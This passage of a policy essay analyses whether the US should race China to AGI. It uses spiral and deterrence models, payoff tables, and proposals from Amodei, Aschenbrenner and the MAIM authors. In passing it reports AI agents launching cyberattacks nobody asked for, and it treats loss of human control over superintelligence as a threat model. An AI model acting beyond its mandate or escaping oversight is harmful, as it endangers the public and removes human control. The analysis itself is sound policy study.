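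### How China might respond

A frightened China could try to steal the American system. Katzke and Futerman argue that this leaves Washington with a dilemma. If Chinese spies can copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, China can keep pace at little cost and the United States gains very little from the race. If they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Extreme security may also put off talented researchers, and concentrating the project in a few places makes it an easier target.

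They see three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case they are not racing and the United States does not need to;
- it can hide its progress, which is unlikely when rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers;
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning, which implies a close race and no spare time for safety.

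An attack would probably be limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest it could involve cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, with the attacker hoping that Washington would not answer with a full nuclear attack. Triolo also sees a risk to Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI using those chips, it might move against the island even if it would not have done so otherwise. He also warns that nobody will know exactly when a system crosses the decisive threshold, and that this uncertainty could tempt either side to strike early.

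However, nuclear-armed states rarely attack each other's weapons programmes. Rendall and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine either country going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and one in two.

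The Cuban example supports only part of their case. It shows that a government will take a grave risk to prevent a shift in power, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. The missiles were also unmistakably weapons, while data centres are much more ambiguous.

War games are also inconclusive. Katzke and Futerman cite a study of the war game Intelligence Rising, in which states that fell behind regularly fought the leader. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such games help planners find possibilities they have missed, but when a moderator sets the odds, the result partly reflects the moderator's existing beliefs.

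Katzke and Futerman's claims about timing are also in some tension. The sudden jump in military power that would make superintelligence decisive would also leave a rival little time to notice and attack. They answer that the construction beforehand would reveal the project. It might, but a company building data centres to sell ordinary AI services would produce many of the same signs, so China could miss a real bid for superintelligence or mistake a commercial project for one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about a similar mistake, in which a state fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system there.

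The spiral could happen without an attack if China put more money, chips and people into AGI. This seems the most likely response because it carries little immediate danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why an American race to AGI would encourage it. Chinese leaders might conclude that only racing can stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. They might also wrongly conclude that mutual restraint has become impossible. In the game, the first belief makes coming second look worse and the second lowers trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that racing would change what a rival believes about its incentives than that it would change the incentives themselves.

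A Chinese build-up would not end the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Each government might think it was ahead and so enter a crisis expecting to win.

### How Washington would read the response

The argument describes a spiral in Van Evera's stricter sense only because of its fourth premise. Two rational and well-informed governments, such as Katzke and Futerman assume, could race without misreading each other. Washington blunders when it forgets that its own claims frightened Beijing and takes the Chinese build-up as evidence of a plan to dominate.

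The best evidence that Washington might do this comes from events that Triolo recounts. The Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite American export controls. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the US government to keep the controls strict. In April, Washington banned exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell there under the earlier rules. Amodei had warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", but he later favoured winning it.

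None of this proves that Americans misread China. A government might tighten controls because a competitor has become stronger, without drawing any conclusion about why. The later decision to allow H200 sales does not seem to fit a government that treats each Chinese advance as another reason for firmness. If China had been racing all along, Washington would be right to see a build-up as evidence of that, so the fourth premise depends on the first.

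### Why the winner might also lose

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could not safely win a spiral, because of the same assumptions people use to justify racing. They describe three successive barriers: war with a rival, loss of control over the system, and the concentration of power at home. A spiral might be worth starting if the United States could overcome all three.

If superintelligence can defeat every military on Earth, it can also defeat the military of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing to an enemy. Losing control would also be more likely, because the leading system would have to pull far ahead of every other AI system as well as existing armies. That suggests very rapid improvement and little time to adapt safety methods, and a race shortens that time further.

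An American government that kept control of the system would face the third barrier. Whichever company, agency or project leader held the system would have the same decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think that a successful project, built quickly and in secret, would probably destroy liberal democracy from within, even though advocates of racing often say they want to protect it from an authoritarian victor.

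Katzke and Futerman's argument does not apply to everyone who wants the United States to lead in AI. They accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and someone who wants economic growth or a modest military edge need not think superintelligence is decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. The table below uses the same payoffs and formula as the earlier game, where R is the payoff for mutual restraint, T for racing alone, P for a mutual race and S for holding back alone.

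| Step in the argument | R | T | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing are right | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Building AGI first may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the figure of 0.33 is illustrative. In the table, the dangers of a mutual race do not change the answer, and doubts about dominance help only a state that is completely certain its rival will hold back. The argument therefore depends on the last step, which makes restraint realistic, but they leave aside how likely such cooperation is. They could have made a stronger case by lowering both T and P to account for danger, since a state that races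 alone can also lose control of its system.

The table also shows roughly what effect a decisive-advantage claim could have. If both governments became convinced by such a claim that the winner would dominate, T would go back up to 4, and the trust needed would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, even with the benefits of cooperation included.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why speed harms safety research. If racing doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it in their own work, before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if the race keeps a government from stopping when a system fails them. Some officials already seem willing to accept less safety for more speed. The International Center for Law & Economics quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wants to integrate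 AI into military systems quickly, as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

Rendall and colleagues add loss of control to the two older dangers of an arms race: that the other side wins, or that the race leads to war. They think this new danger also offers a way to reassure China without giving up much. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about preventing this. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would require little trust and might build some. The comparison is weaker if the same research also helps a rival build more capable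 systems.

### Creating a race or speeding one up

Some people warn that decisive-advantage claims could create a race, and others that they make an existing race faster and more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the first argument, warning that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. So do Rendall and colleagues, who write that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Triolo is closer to the second, since he thinks the prophecy already seems to be fulfilling itself and treats DeepSeek and the telecoms company Huawei as serious competitors to American firms.

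Showing that American claims about AGI create a race would require evidence that China was not racing beforehand and that the claims changed its course. These writers offer a good deal of evidence for the first point. For the second, they offer a plausible mechanism but cannot trace any Chinese decision to an American claim. The fear that such claims could create a race is reasonable but not yet proven.

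The idea that calling AGI decisive speeds up a race has better support than the idea that it starts one, because it does not depend on the first premise. Even if China is already racing, more fear on both sides would leave less time for safety research and create more reason to consider sabotage. The arguments about war and loss of control apply no matter who started the race.

But speeding up a race is a weaker charge. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes what it calls the "race thesis", which holds that trying to build decisive AI is the best way for the United States to ensure that its values prevail, even if this provokes its rivals. Someone who holds this view can accept that American claims make China move faster and still want to race, because the United States might otherwise lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not refute this. In all their tables, a state that expects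 its rival to race does better by racing too.

The spiral argument is stronger against calling AGI decisive than against building it quickly. A government might decide that it has to build AGI quickly, but that gives it no reason to tell Beijing that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. The claim's main uses are domestic. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that American AI companies cite the race when they ask for new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation.

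## The case that holding back invites exploitation

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in AI also fear that humans could lose control of it. They differ from the writers who warn of a spiral over what American restraint would achieve. They expect China to carry on regardless, so holding back would cost the United States both its security and its best chance of making AI safe. Few of them cite Jervis, but their argument resembles the deterrence model. It has four premises:

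1. AGI or superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, or is likely enough to do so that governments must plan for it.
2. The Chinese Communist Party would use that advantage to dominate other countries.
3. China would pocket American restraint, taking the benefit and giving nothing back.
4. A clear American lead would make Beijing accept terms and buy time for safety research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have written the best-known versions.

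### Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead"

Aschenbrenner published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he argues that current trends lead to AGI by about 2027. In his account, AGI then speeds up AI research, vastly superhuman systems follow about a year later, and these accelerate every field of science and technology, which creates the military advantage. He illustrates this advantage with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better technology routed one of the world's largest armies.

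Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could hold in a close race. Governments that feared superintelligence would also see that a few months' head start could decide who dominated, and each would expect the other to break the agreement. He therefore wants democracies to have what he calls a healthy lead, which he considers decisive for safety. A country that is a year or two ahead can spend some of that time making its systems safe, which a lead of a month or two would not allow. He also thinks the leader could enforce safety rules on everyone else, much as the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up building bombs.

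That precedent offers little guidance on China. The nuclear rules mostly restrained countries much weaker than the superpowers, and the United States negotiated the 1968 non-proliferation treaty together with the Soviet Union, its main rival. China tested a bomb in 1964 and did not join the treaty until 1992.

### Amodei's entente and his call to slow down

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its isolated adversaries preferred to stop competing and accept the same bargain. When ChinaTalk asked how support for export controls fitted with his earlier warnings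 about racing, Amodei said the two "aren't really opposed", explaining that he was worried about a race between equally matched countries.

By September 2026, Amodei thought American companies were also moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that they must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei believed that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating speed limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

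Competition with China limits how much Amodei would slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply, describes the limit: companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, so Amodei also wants to protect the lead. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wants Washington to block sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese users from reaching foreign data centres remotely.

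A slowdown can give American companies extra time for safety work equal to their lead over China, which the chip controls help protect. Suppose they are 12 months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans drop to half speed and China does not, China catches up after 24 months. The Americans make 12 months' progress in that time, which leaves 12 extra months for safety work. A sharper or gentler slowdown gives the same result.

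If export controls hold China to three-quarters of its normal speed, it needs 48 months to catch up. The Americans make 24 months' progress in that time, so the time gained doubles to 24 months. In general, if the Americans slow to a fraction v of normal speed and China moves at a faster fraction u, a lead of L months gives the Americans L(1 − v)/(u − v) extra months.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", but companies that use their lead to work on safety will lose it unless China slows down too. Once the lead is gone, it can't be used to persuade Beijing to accept terms.

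Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the plan's last step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In his September essay, Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to run safety risks that American companies are working to prevent. He argues that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

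Bauschard wants the United States to keep pace with China but thinks Amodei has skipped some steps. Turning a better model into drones also takes minerals, factories, energy and units trained to use them. One country might lead in frontier models while the other leads in robotics, and a lead in models might vanish with the next release. These are fair objections to the idea that the best model wins everything. If they are right, though, a Chinese lead may be more worrying than an American one of the same size, since a country with more factories can turn the same AI into more drones.

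The Gulf War is also a poor guide to a war with China, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a state could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Supporters of staying ahead can reply that they don't need to be certain that AI is decisive. Wrongly trusting China could be an irreversible mistake, while wrongly distrusting it wastes money and damages relations. If these were the only risks, even a 10 per cent chance would justify a large effort to stay ahead. But a race could also end in nuclear war or loss of control over AI, which may be just as permanent. Caution therefore does not favour either side until someone estimates how likely each disaster is and how much racing adds to the risk.

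The argument also depends on what the Chinese Communist Party would do with a lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the party wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei calls China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and adds, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the Chinese press that Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with Chinese open-source models. Chhabra may still be right, but checking his claim requires evidence from China.

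The argument might work even if China's aims are modest, since a state that wanted only safety could still use a decisive lead to disarm its rivals. But Beijing has the same reason to fear an American lead. To avoid that symmetry, supporters of staying ahead have to argue that a democracy would use such power more gently. Amodei does not take this for granted. In the essay that Axios quotes, he lists AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

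### Why chips are the clearest case

American restraint could fail in two ways. China might continue at its own pace and gain ground while the Americans slowed down, or, as the deterrence model predicts, it might take restraint as weakness and demand more. Amodei's limit on slowing assumes only that China would continue, which is much easier to defend. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to the limited slowdown Amodei wants.

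The case against restraint is strongest for advanced chips because they are cumulative in Van Evera's sense, meaning that they add to a rival's power to take more. Giving way on the wording of a joint statement gains China little beyond the wording, but if Washington lets China buy advanced chips, which it cannot take back, Chinese companies can train better models, use those models to help develop the next ones, and sell services that pay for more chips.

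Transformer describes how American policy came to treat chips as a chokepoint for slowing China. Chhabra testified that chips are the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will reach 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If so, China cannot soon replace the chips it is unable to buy with its own. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, complain that Washington says it wants to win the AI race but protects loopholes that China can exploit.

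But chips lose their relative value quickly. If the world's computing power doubles every year, a batch that makes up 8 per cent of it today will make up 1 per cent in three years. The things people make with the chips, such as models, profits and know-how, last longer. Chips are therefore most cumulative if AI greatly speeds up its own development, because a few months of extra computing power could then matter for years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) treats this kind of self-improvement as central to the debate over American technology controls. If the effect is weak, selling last year's chips concedes much less. Renting out computing power concedes less than selling chips because Washington can cut off access later, although China would keep any models it had already trained.

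Van Evera's other conditions support different policies. China's strength favours firmness, but legitimacy favours restraint if Chinese leaders sincerely believe they have a right to buy chips. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", but a public statement is weak evidence of what leaders privately believe.

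Denying China chips limits what it can do, but its reaction depends partly on how legitimate it considers the denial. Export controls are therefore easier to defend as a way to slow China down than as a way to change its mind.

### Deterring, compelling and outrunning

People in this debate use "deterrence" for three different aims: deterring an attack, compelling a rival to stop something it is already doing, and getting ahead of a rival. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished the first two in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he introduced the word "compellence".

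| American aim | What China would have to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deter an attack | Leave Taiwan or American data centres alone | China doubts the threat, or expects to suffer even if it complies |
| Compel a halt | Stop or limit an AI programme that is under way | China refuses, hides the work or expects further demands |
| Outrun China | Nothing | China copies the technology, catches up or attacks |

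Compelling a government to stop something is usually harder than deterring it from starting. A government that stays out of Taiwan can say it never planned to invade, but one that shuts down an AI programme under pressure has visibly given in. Outsiders would also find it harder to confirm that a programme had stopped than to see that no invasion had happened. Even if American threats have kept China from attacking Taiwan, similar threats might not persuade it to give up AGI.

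Outrunning China does not depend on what China believes, because a shortage of chips slows a government whether it is frightened or ambitious. Someone can therefore accept that export controls make China more hostile and still support them, as long as the controls slow China more than the hostility speeds it up. This practical argument for staying ahead does not depend on the deterrence model.

Amodei's entente combines all three aims. Withholding chips would help the democracies outrun China, their military superiority would deter an attack, and the final bargain would compel China to stop competing. His plan for pacing relies mainly on outrunning China, because the lead makes the slowdown possible.

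### A threat needs an assurance

Schelling also pointed out that a threat works only if the other side expects to be safe when it complies. A person told to stop walking or be shot has no reason to stop if he expects to be shot anyway. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compel China to accept permanent American dominance. If China held back and the United States gained a decisive advantage, no one could enforce any earlier American promise.

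Some statements make the problem worse. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes Aschenbrenner telling an interviewer that the stakes include "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives". Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" recalls the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power. A Chinese leader could reasonably take either remark to mean that the party would not survive compliance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, also complains that Amodei admits pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly seeks to widen the American lead.

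Amodei's entente offers China a share of the benefits and could settle for a temporary lead. Amodei also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Rendall and colleagues say AGI might one day help countries make binding commitments, but a promise that depends on AGI could not reassure China before the United States had it.

Washington could offer a more immediate assurance by promising to lift chip controls once China accepted limits that both sides could check. The best argument for withholding chips is that they are cumulative, but people who accept that argument will be reluctant to make this offer because it would give China the resource they most want to deny it.

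A lead also affects the two governments' choices differently. In the earlier game, when losing was catastrophic, a government needed trust of 0.89 to hold back. Suppose a comfortable lead lets the United States hold back alone for a while without losing, raising its payoff for doing so from −6 to 0. The trust it needs then falls to 0.67. China's payoff for holding back alone does not improve and may get worse. An American lead therefore makes it easier for the United States to hold back, but China will probably not do the same unless the United States also does something to reassure it.

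### Short leads and stolen leads

Even a secure lead might be too short. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Suppose "many" means five and the lead is 12 months. If the Americans stopped completely for five years, controls would have to hold China to a fifth of its normal speed to keep it from overtaking them. If they instead continued at half speed for ten years, controls would have to hold China to 60 per cent of its normal speed throughout.

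Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. According to the deterrence model, threats are least credible after a period of restraint. That matters less here, because the United States could start outrunning China again whether or not Beijing believed it would, though it would have lost some of its lead.

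China might also steal the technology. In a 2024 chapter summary that BMann Consulting reprints, Aschenbrenner complained that American AI companies were handing China the key secrets of AGI "on a silver platter". If China could copy a finished model, it would have the same system without having spent the extra time on safety.

Chinese companies can narrow the gap through distillation, without breaking into a data centre. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) explained that distillation uses the outputs of a more advanced model to improve a weaker one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing it to American models through thousands of fake accounts. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic thought Chinese rivals were rapidly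 closing the gap this way.

If Anthropic is right, the American lead is less secure, but American companies may also have more room to slow down. A company that depends on copying the leader has less to copy when the leader slows, so it will not necessarily overtake it. How much American companies can slow down depends on how far Chinese labs could advance on their own.

Many safety measures would use up little of America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. This is a good answer to people who oppose all safety rules because of China, but it does not cover the slowdown of a year or more that Amodei and Lifland think the danger requires.

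### Who would spend the lead on safety

A national lead does not give any one company time to spare. If American labs are a year ahead of China but only two months apart, a lab that slows down alone for a year falls behind its American competitors long before China catches up. Amodei therefore wants companies to coordinate, but he says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

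In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can be trusted to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its head, Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei agrees that commercial competition can push companies to neglect safety, but replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission, and that its example pushes other companies to improve. Even if Amodei is right about Anthropic, a plan for the whole industry cannot depend on every company behaving that way.

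Governments may be no more willing to slow down. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on the work of the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century efforts to remove threats to humanity failed because governments treated those threats as matters of national defence. A government that treats AI this way will try to extend its lead over China and see a year spent on safety as a year lost. Anthropic itself urges democracies to build a "commanding lead" by 2028, and a government that believes AGI is decisive may never feel that its lead is big enough to let it slow down.

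Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would set speed limits to prevent fully automated AI development. A binding limit could make companies use the lead for safety even if they would rather compete. But Congress would have to pass it while the Treasury secretary was telling the public that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

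## Positions that combine the two models or reject both

Some people accept that a bid for superintelligence would frighten a rival into hostility, but still think threats are the best way to keep the peace. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

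### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

The argument for MAIM begins with two fears that Katzke and Futerman describe. The only state with superintelligence might dominate its rivals, or it might lose control of the system. Each possibility gives its rivals a reason to interfere before the project is finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone plans for it. These projects are vulnerable because data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja want to make sabotage predictable. States would tell each other which projects alarm them, start with mild measures such as covertly degrading a training run, and escalate to cyberattacks or physical strikes only if the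 project continued. They would also avoid hardening their own projects too heavily, and would eventually add inspections.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. A state practising MAIM instead threatens to act before its rival's project succeeds.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) keeps the spiral model's explanation of conflict but replaces its remedy, conciliation, with a threat. It also does not rely on the deterrence model's assumption that the adversary is expansionist. Because the threat is against an AI project, it should in principle restrain a frightened government as well as an ambitious one.

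In the game, the prospect of sabotage lowers T, the payoff for racing alone, and raises S, the payoff for holding back alone. Take the case in which no level of trust was enough, with R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = −6. Suppose successful sabotage of a lone racer gives each state a payoff of 1, and P, the payoff for a mutual race, stays the same.

| Chance that sabotage works | T | S | Trust needed |
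|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −6 | No level is enough |
| 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 |

Reliable sabotage would make restraint much easier, but trust doesn't help at all unless sabotage works more than a quarter of the time. The state that holds back must also be willing to attempt sabotage. If sabotage led to a war with a payoff of −10 for both states, that state would be better off accepting domination at −6, so its threat would be a bluff.

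### Doubts about red lines and sabotage

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The deterring state also needs both credible means and credible will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival could gain, and the rival must respond to such harms and gains.

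Hendrycks and his co-authors' main example of a red line is fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems build the next generation without human help. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react, and that companies could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Amodei describes this kind of gradual change when he says that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. Developers also struggle to predict their own models' abilities, and foreign intelligence services know less than the developers do.

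In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. The comparison is imperfect because a company can automate its research without outsiders noticing, whereas everyone would notice if the power grid went down. The MIRI essay would put the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits.

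MAIM also works only if states can see each other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposers admit. States could use threats to demand inspections, but the MIRI essay calls this circular, since without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. They are right, but under MAIM a state that misreads its rival could be led to attack, while in an ordinary race it might only build faster.

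Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. According to the MIRI essay, developers whose training run is corrupted can return to the last clean copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. A delay is minor compared with a chance at world dominance, so the deterring state might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely.

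Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a related objection in March 2025. They argued that a country loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a rival that races anyway, because the rival has to spend money on protection and has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods.

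MAIM's proponents also say that if the rival hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This is close to Acheson's mistake about the NATO treaty. A state that only wanted security would also protect its data centres if another country threatened to blow them up. MAIM could therefore cause the kind of misreading described in the spiral model.

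### Who would carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the threat of sabotage may not be believable. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Governments also regard training AI as a normal activity, but not firing missiles at data centres.

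Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND writers' description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the bid for dominance as aggression and the threat as self-defence. Beijing could believe it was defending itself while Washington believed it was being blackmailed, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might refuse a sensible settlement because it felt like giving in to blackmail.

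In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely the United States and China are to behave as MAIM predicts. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. These figures are one person's judgement, but they show that several likely steps can be unlikely to all happen. The remaining 75 per cent includes some of the worst outcomes, such as an American government that responds to sabotage by escalating.

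An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is more pessimistic about deterrence, arguing that if the first state to build AGI wins everything, each government will launch an unsafe system rather than let the other launch first. The argument assumes that losing is as bad as a catastrophe and that nobody can interrupt the leading state. MAIM's supporters can agree about the stakes and still reject the conclusion, as long as sabotage works.

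### If nuclear deterrence survives

MAIM's supporters and the Lowy article both assume that AGI or superintelligence could give one state complete supremacy. The five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) start from more varied premises. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers.

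James Fearon, whose doubts Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that AGI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army. To escape this vulnerability, a state would need either a strike that disabled all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation realistically, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success. The target could make the task harder by using decoys or cutting its command systems off from outside networks. It could also choose some of its moves by tossing a coin, and no intelligence could predict the result without more information.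 A perfect defence would have to stop both missiles and bombs smuggled in among other contraband.

Wealth would not solve the problem either. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2 per cent of China's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, where size and strength matter most. Nuclear powers are in something more like an auction. They bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

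Fearon rejects the premise that coming second in AI would put a nuclear-armed country at its rival's mercy. Without that premise, the game's payoff for losing (S) rises because losing is bearable, and its payoff for winning (T) falls because winning brings less power over the loser. With the payoffs of the ordinary rivalry, the trust needed for restraint returns to 0.67. China has less reason to fear an American lead, and the United States could correct its course if restraint proved to be a mistake.

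The two models would still matter in more familiar disputes. Neither world war required a decisive technology, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. One of his examples is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks states might build more nuclear weapons, or adopt riskier ways of controlling them, if AI made a first strike look more promising. In a crisis, each side might then worry that the other was about to strike.

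If AGI could control the minds of generals or whole populations, Fearon offers no defence, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own, so his argument does not answer people who oppose racing because humans could lose control. He worries most about small groups that use AGI to make biological weapons or spread propaganda. The United States and China have a common interest in keeping such groups from making biological weapons, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

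### What leaders believe about AGI

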